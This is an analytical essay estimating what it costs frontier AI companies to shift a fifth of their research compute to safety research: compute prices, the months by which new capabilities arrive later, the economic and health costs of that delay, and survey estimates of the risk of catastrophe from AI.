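Buying compute from other users will get harder if frontier companies come to use most of it. In an illustrative Epoch AI scenario, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share would reach about 80% within five years. More chips for safety research would then have to come mainly from new production. Companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on new chips and data centers.

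Buying all the extra chips is therefore realistic for a program planned well in advance, or for one company willing to pay high prices, but not for an industry-wide program started at short notice.

### The price in the worked example

If the companies in the example bought the extra compute at the prices they now pay, they would pay the full $30 billion. Capability research would keep its $100 billion a year, and total spending would rise to $220 billion. Safety research would then have 13.6% of all compute. Reaching 15% would take about $23.5 billion a year, or $35 billion overall, because the purchases also increase total compute.

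The $30 billion figure is probably too low if the companies' contracts are older than the recent price increases. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices. If the extra chips cost 40% more than those in existing contracts, the bill would be $42 billion.

The table prices the example's $30 billion of compute in five ways. The revenue figures use Anthropic's ratios.

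| Price used | When it applies | Cost over 18 months (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Power only | The chips would have stood idle | About $1 billion |
| Existing contract prices | Companies can rent more at those prices | $30 billion |
| 40% above contract prices | Companies have to rent at higher current prices | $42 billion |
| $1.25 of revenue per dollar | The chips would have served customers, at the rough marginal rate | $38 billion |
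| $6.80 of revenue per dollar | The chips would have earned as much as the average for paying customers | $204 billion |

The main example moves compute out of capability research instead of buying more. The revenue figures still matter, because the company could have sold those chip-hours to customers. If it chose research because it expected a larger return, then by its own judgment the research was worth at least the marginal revenue it gave up. The loss to society depends instead on how much later new capabilities arrive when capability research loses a fifth of its compute.

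## How much later new capabilities arrive

A company that moves a fifth of its research compute to safety still reaches the same capabilities, only later. It keeps adding chips, so it soon has as much compute for capability research as it had before, and better algorithms let it do more with each chip. In the worked example, with illustrative numbers, the delay is about 1.3 months by the end of an 18-month path. Other reasonable assumptions give delays of 0.8 to 2.6 months.

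### A simple formula

Effective compute is the compute used to train a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose that a model needs a certain amount of it to reach a given level of capability, and that the amount a company has grows by a factor *g* each year. If the company loses a fraction *f* of its compute, it has only 1 − *f* times as much at every date. To catch up with where it would have been, its effective compute has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Over *d* years it grows by *g* to the power *d*. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the delay:

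delay in years = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln(*g*)

After a 20% loss, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 1.25 to return to its previous level. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the delay is 2.9 months.

Algorithms also improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so a given result needs about a sixth as much compute a year later. Hardware and algorithms together would then multiply effective compute by 15 each year, and the delay would be only 1.0 month.

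The delay grows faster than the share of compute lost. With 2.5-fold growth, losing half the compute delays new capabilities by 9.1 months, about three times as long as losing a fifth. Losing nine tenths, as the example's companies would under AI Futures Project's August minimums, delays them by 30 months.

### Why fewer experiments matter

The 1.0-month figure rests on the assumption that algorithms keep improving sixfold a year even if a company runs fewer experiments. But researchers find better algorithms largely by testing ideas on chips. As an illustration, if losing a fifth of the compute also slowed algorithmic progress by a tenth, a capability that would otherwise take 18 months to reach would arrive 2.3 months late instead of 1.0.

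Multiplying 2.5 by six also assumes that hardware and algorithms are independent, which they may not be. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses algorithmic improvements that help far more in large training runs than in small ones. In a hypothetical example, a model design raises efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of four in a run 100,000 times larger. A company with less compute would benefit less from such an improvement and might reject it after a small test. Davidson guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, during which compute doesn't grow much, so this dependence on scale should distort their measurements only slightly.

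### Gan's research clock

Gan's model, built to compare customers and capability research as sources of safety compute, puts these effects into one equation. The pace of capability research is

pace = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε

Here *K* is the company's total compute and *x* is the share used for capability research, so *xK* is the compute for that research. *F* is the capability of the best model so far, and φ(*F*) is how much that model speeds up research. The exponent ε is the compute elasticity of research, the percentage by which the pace changes when research compute changes by 1%. At ε = 1/2, half the compute gives about 71% of the pace, because the pace is proportional to the square root of compute.

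Nobody knows φ, the benefit of having better models to do research with, but it cancels out when we compare two companies. Companies that have reached the same capability have equally useful models, so each further step takes both of them the same amount of research capacity, which is (*xK*)^ε added up over time. The company with less compute takes longer to accumulate it. Gan calls this the research clock, because it measures progress in accumulated capacity instead of months.

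In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed takes 18 months to get from an AI that can take over its coding to one that outperforms top human experts. Compute doubles every six months, so with ε = 1/2, monthly research capacity doubles every 12 months. The total capacity accumulated by month *t* is proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1. This expression equals 1.828 at month 18, so finishing takes 1.828 units of capacity.

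If the company halves its research share, it accumulates capacity at 0.707 times the full-speed rate. It finishes when 2^(*t*/12) − 1 reaches 1.828/0.707, or about 2.59. That happens at month 22.1, which is 4.1 months later than at full speed.

In the worked example, the share falls from 50% to 40%, so the company keeps 80% of its research compute. The square root of 0.8 is 0.894, and dividing 1.828 by 0.894 gives 2.04. The company reaches 2.04 at month 19.3, which is 1.3 months late.

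The delay grows over time. A capability the company would have reached in month 6 arrives 0.6 months late, and one it would have reached in month 12 arrives 1.0 month late. Gan calculates that each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the path by about 0.11 months, in a case where research starts with the same 50% share. At that rate, taking ten points would cause a delay of 1.1 months. The full calculation gives a slightly longer delay because each further point adds more than the last.

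The 19.3-month figure also depends on the company keeping its research share at 40% until it finishes. But the program in the example lasts 18 months, and if the company then returned to 50%, it would finish at month 19.1. The delay would keep shrinking as long as compute kept growing, because a company with more compute needs less time to make up the same lost research. A capability due in month 30 would arrive 0.6 months late.

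### Why growing compute limits the delay

When compute doubles every six months, a company that has lost a fifth of its research compute gets back to its original amount after 1.9 months. It has also made some progress by then, so it is ahead of where the full-speed company started. From then on, it always has as much compute as the full-speed company had 1.9 months earlier. It can therefore never fall more than 1.9 months behind, whatever the value of ε.

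The simple formula gives the same limit when *g* is the growth of compute alone, here fourfold a year. With the slower 2.5-fold growth, the limit is the 2.9 months calculated earlier. If finding better algorithms depends on compute, a company 2.9 months behind in compute can end up nearly that far behind in algorithms too, so the figure may not be too high even though it ignores better algorithms.

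Without growth, the delay has no such limit. Every capability in the example would take 12% longer to reach, so an 18-month path would take 20.1 months. Halving the research share would add 7.5 months instead of 4.1.

If the budget stayed flat, as in the example, and each dollar kept buying the same amount of compute, the delay would be 2.1 months. The main estimate is 1.3 months because compute is growing quickly. It assumes that compute doubles every six months, a fast rate that Gan took from Anthropic's compute spending between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If compute keeps growing at that rate, the diversion would also cost more than $30 billion.

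### How strongly research depends on compute

The elasticity of 1/2 is an assumption and the hardest number in the research clock to check. Gan uses it as a scenario value. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly assumes that researchers' labor and compute for experiments are about equally important to algorithmic progress. In the standard economic formula for combining two inputs, each then has an exponent of 1/2.

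Cotra offers some indirect evidence, starting from an estimate that AI's help with research has made Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before. Training compute also contributes, so if its growth hasn't sped up, the pace of algorithmic progress must have more than doubled. Cotra estimates that it rose 2.5 to 3 times, and allows for 2 to 3 because the inputs are uncertain. If that pace is proportional to the square root of researchers' effective labor, the labor must have risen four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

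An analyst can also work backward from the staff's figure. If labor rose 12-fold and algorithmic progress sped up two- to threefold, labor's exponent would be between 0.28 and 0.44. That leaves 0.56 to 0.72 for compute if the two exponents add to one. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find brings compute's exponent back toward 1/2. But people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and the calculation depends on the formula being right.

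Records of merged code are less subjective. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), of the evaluation organization METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree. This is evidence of a large rise in labor, but "more than double" is too imprecise to narrow down the elasticity.

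The elasticity may be lower than this, because a company that loses compute can drop its least promising experiments first, and its researchers can spend more time planning the rest. But it could rise as AI agents take over more research. Agents run on chips, so a company with less compute would have less labor as well as fewer experiments. If agents did all the work, halving research compute could nearly halve the pace of research, which would mean an elasticity close to one.

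Raising the elasticity from 1/4 to 1 only about doubles the delay in the example, from 0.8 months to 1.7. A higher elasticity makes the initial cut more harmful, but it also means that the company benefits more as its compute grows.

The 1.3-month estimate is based on the capability team keeping all its researchers, with fewer chips per person. If a fifth of the researchers moved to safety research along with the chips, and labor and compute were equally important, the pace would fall by 20% instead of 11%, and the delay would double to 2.6 months.

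| Assumption (illustrative, with an 18-month path at full speed) | Delay at the end of the path |
|---|---|
| Main example: elasticity of 1/2, compute doubling every six months | 1.3 months |
| Elasticity of 1/4 | 0.8 months |
| Elasticity of 1 | 1.7 months |
| Compute growing 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 months |
| No growth in compute | 2.1 months |
| A fifth of capability researchers also move | 2.6 months |

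Spillover from safety research to capability shortens the delay. If a fifth of the reassigned compute still advanced capability as much as before, the delay in the main example would fall to about 1.0 month.

### Better algorithms or more hardware

The growth rates of 2.5 and six imply that algorithms account for about two thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Likewise, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years.

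Anthropic also disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks outsiders generally overestimated how much compute this training used, and that training compute predicts the pace of progress less well than they expected. He thinks progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger.

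An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At the October rental price of $2.74 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $190 million, or only roughly 3% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter.

Even so, research may not be able to spare compute easily. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and final training runs use only a small part of it.

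### Whether research has sped up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how fast a frontier company is progressing. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

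The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

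METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

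The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount a year later, so it may have adopted this kind of training at scale later than OpenAI did. METR's concession about late 2025 is consistent with this explanation, but METR thinks AI is the main reason that progress is still so fast.

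Under either explanation, faster progress shortens the delay in months. If the example's full-speed path took nine months instead of 18, moving the same share of compute would delay its end by 0.8 months. The shorter delay wouldn't necessarily lower the economic cost, because each month would bring more new capability. The explanations differ more in what they imply about the elasticity. If AI agents are doing much of the work, research probably depends more on compute than it used to, but a late change in training methods would not imply that.

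### A year from a cap, three days from a pause

AI Futures Project has modeled the delay from two very different measures. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that one of them, capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" (when AI starts improving itself very rapidly) by about a year.

Anthropic has already taken the other measure. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies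 are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a much smaller effect. In the group's model, the pause delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The main reason for the difference is that Anthropic postponed a single training run, whereas the cap would cover all capability research. Anthropic's researchers could keep testing ideas during the delay, and could even use chips reserved for the run. When pretraining starts in January, they can apply whatever they have learned since November.

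Suppose the postponed run would have used 10% of Anthropic's research compute, and those chips stood idle for six weeks. With an elasticity of 1/2, the pace of research would fall by about 5%, a delay of roughly two days on the research clock. The run may well be larger than that. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that it would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Most of this year's Claude models stayed below about a fifteenth of that. If the run would have used 30% of research compute, six weeks of idle chips would cause a delay of about a week. Using the chips for other research would shorten the delay in both cases.

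In Dean and Larsen's invented example, capability research starts with 66% of compute, so the 15% cap would take away more than three quarters of its compute. At the same elasticity, the pace of progress would at first fall by about half, which would set progress back by about 22 days over the first six weeks. That is roughly nine times the modeled effect of Anthropic's pause, and the cap would last much longer than six weeks.

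Over Gan's 18-month path, the research clock gives a delay of 9.3 months for this cap if compute doubles every six months, and 11.4 months if it grows 2.5-fold a year. Both are close to the group's estimate of a year, which comes from a different model. In the simple formula, losing a fifth of the compute, as in the worked example, causes 15% as much delay as losing 77%. If the larger loss causes a year's delay, the smaller one causes about 1.8 months, which is somewhat longer than the example's 1.3 months but within the range in the table.

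Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop its successors. Lifland's median estimate is that this would delay an AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and one that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it continued throughout this period. Those delays are much longer than the delay from the six-week pause in pretraining.

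The wait has more effect because it keeps researchers working with older models, and every later model also reaches them late. This matters most once AI does much of the research. elifland and romeo (2026) explain in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that a compute cap slows research immediately, while waiting periods have more of their effect in the longer term. Gan's equation covers only the cap. It assumes researchers can use each new model as soon as it exists, so φ would no longer cancel out if a rule made them wait.

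In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability to alignment and safety work. If labor matters as much as the example assumes, the move could delay capabilities more than the pause in pretraining does.

The two to three days also measure only the delay in dangerous capabilities. Customers who need the postponed model itself could still get it six weeks late, unless Anthropic makes up time later in training or improves its existing models enough to fill the gap.

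## What a delay costs the economy

If new AI capabilities would permanently add 10% to US output, getting them 1.3 months late would cost about $330 billion. If they would double output, the same delay would cost about $3.3 trillion. Both figures are illustrative, and economists disagree enormously about how large the gain would be.

### The cost of receiving a benefit late

Suppose a new capability brings a stream of benefits with a present value of PV. This is the sum of all the future benefits, with later ones counting for less according to a yearly discount rate *r*. If the whole stream starts *d* years late, it is worth only e^(−*rd*) times as much, so the loss is

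loss = (1 − e^(−*rd*)) × PV

For a steady gain of *b* dollars a year that lasts forever, PV is *b*/*r*. When the delay is short, 1 − e^(−*rd*) is almost exactly *rd*, so the discount rate cancels and the loss is about *b* × *d*, or *d* years of the gain. The economy goes without the gain for *d* years, and after that it is as well off as it would have been without the delay.

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) puts US output at about $31 trillion a year in January 2026, so a 10% gain is worth $3.1 trillion a year. The delay in the worked example is 1.27 months before rounding, or 0.106 years, so it costs $330 billion. Any discount rate up to 7% changes this result by less than half a percent. If the gain were $31 trillion a year, the same delay would cost $3.3 trillion.

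*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to study delays in releasing downloadable models. It includes the benefits people receive before the release as well as after it, so people lose only the difference between the two while they wait. Likewise, *b* in the worked example should cover only the benefits that new capabilities add to those of existing models.

Businesses take years to adopt a new technology, but slow adoption doesn't by itself make the loss much smaller. If use spreads steadily over ten years and the whole process starts 1.3 months late, output is slightly lower throughout those years, and the shortfall adds up to 1.3 months of the full gain. Discounting at 3% reduces the loss from $330 billion to about $280 billion because it comes later.

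### When the lag shrinks or never ends

The formula applies the same delay to every benefit. In the example, however, the delay shrinks over time if companies return to their old research share after 18 months. Capabilities due in month 18 arrive 1.1 months late, and those due in month 30 arrive 0.6 months late. If each group accounted for half of the 10% gain, the loss would be about $220 billion.

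The loss can also be much larger than the formula suggests, if AI keeps adding to output and the slowed companies never catch up. Suppose, for illustration, that better AI raises yearly output by another $310 billion every year. A permanent lag of 1.3 months would then make output about $33 billion lower in every future year. The present value of that loss depends heavily on the discount rate. It is $1.1 trillion at 3% and half as much at 6%.

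Whether the gains keep growing depends on what kind of technology AI is. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, distinguish innovations whose effect on growth fades once everyone has adopted them from those with long-lasting effects. The second group includes technologies that prompt many further inventions and those that improve the process of invention. If AI is in the second group, an analyst needs to know both how far companies first fall behind and whether they ever catch up.

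A delay that changes which company or country leads needs a separate analysis, because the loss then depends on what the new leader does.

### What AI has added so far

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts US spending on data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, Furman estimates that the increase in this spending since mid-2024 had raised output by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The effect is small because the country imports most of the equipment, and imports don't count toward GDP. Including the boom in AI stocks, which leads shareholders to spend more, raises the estimate to 0.6%.

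These effects come from building data centers and owning AI shares, so they don't belong in *b*. The companies in the example still spend $200 billion a year on compute, but a program that frightened investors could have a separate cost. Furman estimates that losing both the building boom and the AI stock gains would lower growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second. Output would then be roughly $230 billion a year lower. Moving a fifth of research compute seems unlikely to cause anything that severe.

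The productivity gains from using AI are much harder to find. Furman sees small, debatable signs of them. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that AI's effect on national productivity has been small and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

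The Kansas City Fed (2026) found that between late 2023 and mid-2025, productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI. It also compared each industry's contribution to national productivity growth with its contribution in the 2010s. Differences in AI use explained only about 3% of the variation in how much those contributions changed.

A delay postpones future gains, so small productivity effects today don't show that the delay would be cheap. Carollo and colleagues themselves think large and lasting productivity effects are likely. An analyst therefore has to rely on forecasts to estimate the cost.

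### Cautious forecasts

The best-known cautious forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. He multiplied four numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, the share of those that would be profitable to automate, the average cost saving, and labor's share of the value produced.

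The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula. Acemoglu used 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5%, which give a gain of 0.66% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel used 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, and got 6.8%. None of their inputs is more than three times Acemoglu's, but their result is about ten times as large.

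If Acemoglu is right, a 1.3-month delay costs about $22 billion, less than the $30 billion cost of the diverted compute. The Congressional Budget Office is only slightly more optimistic about AI. According to BMO Economics, it assumes that AI will raise output by 1% by 2036, in which case the delay costs about $33 billion.

Most experts also expect fairly ordinary growth. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey, completed in February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median forecast was economic growth of 2.5% a year. The working paper on the survey, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compares this with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The half-point difference from the medium-run forecasts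 may not all come from AI.

The economists expected AI to improve a lot. They gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, it outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Even in that scenario, their median growth forecast was only 3.5% a year. At that rate, the economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion in their main forecast. Those who expected modest growth pointed out that power plants and data centers take years to build, that some industries will still depend on human labor, and that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity.

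Some older forecasts are higher. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) includes two from 2023. Goldman Sachs expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth, and the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expected 2.8. Over ten years, these would make output roughly 16% and 32% larger.

### Forecasts of much faster growth

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths to 2030. Anthropic published the paper and has an interest in optimistic forecasts, but the authors don't claim to know which path is most likely. In the modest scenario, AI can affect 20% of tasks and does 20% of that work. In the substantial scenario, it can affect 30% of tasks and does 40% of that work. The extreme scenario raises these shares to 50% and 60%, so AI does nearly a third of all the work in the economy. The assumed cost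 savings also rise with each scenario.

Depending on the scenario, the economy in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% larger than it would be without AI. The worked example's 10% gain is close to the substantial scenario's 8.3%. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year. If it stayed that high, in a little over five years AI would be adding as much as the whole economy produces today, as in the example's high case.

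Two other sources suggest that growth this fast is at least worth considering. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a model that infers future growth from investment by the five largest cloud and internet companies, which is on course to rise from about $380 billion in 2025 to $1.09 trillion in 2027. If the companies are investing rationally, the model implies that average growth will rise from 2% to 7%. But companies overinvested in earlier booms, and the model leaves out frictions that would slow growth. The blogger Bayesian Investor, one of the forecasters in the 2026 survey, predicted growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy more than 250 times as large.

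The table applies each forecast to today's output of $31 trillion. Most of the costs are probably too high because the calculations treat every gain as permanent and entirely dependent on the delayed capabilities.

| Forecast | Gain in US output | Cost of a 1.3-month delay (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (productivity only) | 0.66% | $22 billion |
| Congressional Budget Office | 1% | $33 billion |
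| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 1.6% | $53 billion |
| Aghion and Bunel (productivity only) | 6.8% | $220 billion |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 8.3% | $270 billion |
| Worked example | 10% | $330 billion |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 32% | $1.1 trillion |
| Worked example, high case | 100% | $3.3 trillion |

An analyst who can't choose between forecasts can weight each cost by its probability. Very large gains then add a lot to the expected cost, even if they are unlikely. A 10% chance of the high case adds $330 billion, as much as a guaranteed gain of 10%. But an extra dollar means less to people who have become much richer, which matters when weighing income against survival, as *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) does.

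All these figures cover only the United States. People in other countries use the same models and would wait for the same improvements, so the cost to the world would be higher.

### Deaths that earlier medicine would have prevented

Economic output also leaves out much of the value of better health. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the strongest case that delay leads to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers an AI so far beyond human ability that it could cure all diseases and reverse aging. About 170,000 people die every day worldwide. If such an AI would prevent nearly all of those deaths, a 1.3-month delay would lead to about 6.6 million more deaths.

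That is an upper limit for the worked example. If the delayed capabilities would prevent only 1% of deaths, the delay would cause about 66,000 deaths. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. But a treatment discovered 1.3 months late also enters trials late, so slow trials postpone the deaths caused by the delay without preventing them. The death toll would be lower only if something other than the date of discovery, such as a shortage of trial sites, determined when patients got the treatment.

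Bostrom compares these deaths with the risk that superintelligence kills everyone. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept their risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching superintelligence immediately, rather than never, would therefore raise life expectancy as long as its chance of killing everyone was below 97%.

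The choice is less extreme if waiting makes the launch safer. Bostrom's simplest model gives the best waiting time as

*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *s*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

These estimates assume that a successful launch cuts the yearly death rate from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,400, and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk of catastrophe each year. If launching today carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, the best wait is about eight months. At 50% it is more than nine years, and at 5% there is no reason to wait.

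The model overstates how many people would die during the first months of waiting. Its yearly death rate of 1/40 would mean about 205 million deaths a year in a world of 8.2 billion people, but the actual figure is 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is less than a third as many. Bostrom chose the rate to give people 40 more years of life on average, but most of them are young and face little risk of dying in the next few months.

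In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use, when researchers can test the finished system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The worked example does nearly the opposite by slowing development. But it also triples the compute for safety research, and safety in Bostrom's models improves with time regardless of compute, so we can't use them to judge whether this trade is a good one.

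Critics mostly object to what Bostrom counts. The mathematician Olle Häggström points out that the analysis leaves out future generations. He also argues in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would refuse even a small chance of human extinction in exchange for a very long life. He thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

One commenter on a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that a partly successful launch could leave many people in permanent servitude, an outcome missing from Bostrom's comparison of long life with death. Another wanted an estimate of the probability that ordinary medical research will extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. He also replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as a complete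 moral view, but thinks its implications are worth working out.

If medicine progresses without advanced AI, a delay would cause fewer deaths. The other objections don't change that number, but they affect how much risk people should accept to prevent those deaths.

### Gains that the delay does not postpone

Businesses can keep finding uses for existing models while they wait for better ones. In November 2025 Anthropic estimated that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth. BMO Economics reports that the company later reduced this to 1.0 to 1.2 points. Even at the lower rate, productivity would rise by 10 to 13% over ten years, about as much as the whole gain in the worked example. The program wouldn't postpone this gain from existing models, because customers keep all their compute.

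Most forecasts combine the gains from existing models with the gains from better future ones. An analyst who uses the total for *b* therefore overstates the cost of the delay by including gains that would arrive on time. If half of the 8.3% gain in the substantial scenario came from models that already exist, the cost of the delay would fall from $270 billion to about $140 billion.

Many firms also won't be ready for a new capability when it appears. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, says that large firms have to reorganize their data and invest in other changes before AI makes them much more productive (赵, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, 2026). A firm that needs another two years to make these changes loses nothing if the model it will eventually use arrives 1.3 months late. If, for illustration, firms responsible for only a quarter of the 10% gain were ready on time, the delay would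 cost about $80 billion. It would cost the full $330 billion if firms started preparing only after seeing what the new model can do.

Slower change could also help workers. Korinek and colleagues assume that workers displaced by AI must look for jobs in other occupations. In their extreme scenario, nearly one in five workers in cognitive jobs is unemployed by 2030, and the national unemployment rate is almost 12%. Faster adoption could be more disruptive, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), but the growth it brings could produce tax revenue to support workers who lose out.

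The example's delay is too short to help displaced workers much, since spreading the same job losses over 19.3 months instead of 18 would slow them by about 7%. Economists also disagree about whether slower adoption is better for society as a whole. Gan cites work by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society should adopt a risky technology gradually because it learns about the dangers over time. Gan also cites work by Joshua Gans in which people learn by using the technology, which usually favors faster adoption.

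Workers might not lose much from the delay either. In the extreme scenario, labor's share of national income falls from 60% to 45% while the economy becomes 32% larger. Workers as a group would then earn about 1% less than without AI, and the owners of capital would receive the entire gain unless governments redistributed it. The delay would still cost the economy $1.1 trillion, but it wouldn't reduce workers' total pay.

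## How much risk the extra safety research removes

Under Gan's assumptions, the program in the worked example would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 53%. If safety research is a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, the probability would fall only to about 74%. Both results are illustrative, and little evidence favors one over the other. The 75% starting point is just as uncertain, because estimates of the risk run from almost zero to near certainty.

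### How likely a catastrophe is

Most surveys report much lower figures than 75%, but for different events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Most of that risk is decades away; the corresponding estimates for 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. An analyst who starts from 10% therefore assumes that what researchers learn in an 18-month program will still protect people long afterward.

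That question leaves out an AI takeover that kills few people. A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues covered this case by asking about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because some researchers gave very high estimates. The question did not specify a date or a rate of AI progress.

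The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. When the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question before the event started, the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

Individual experts disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of these estimates are for extinction and others are for a permanent loss of control. Amodei's 10 to 25% is the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

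*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

The 75% in Gan's model comes from AI Futures Project, which used it as the probability of an irreversible AI takeover if companies follow the 18-month path described earlier at full speed. The group thought that rules keeping companies below a set level of risk could reduce this probability to around 40%. It gave both numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how hard the problem is.

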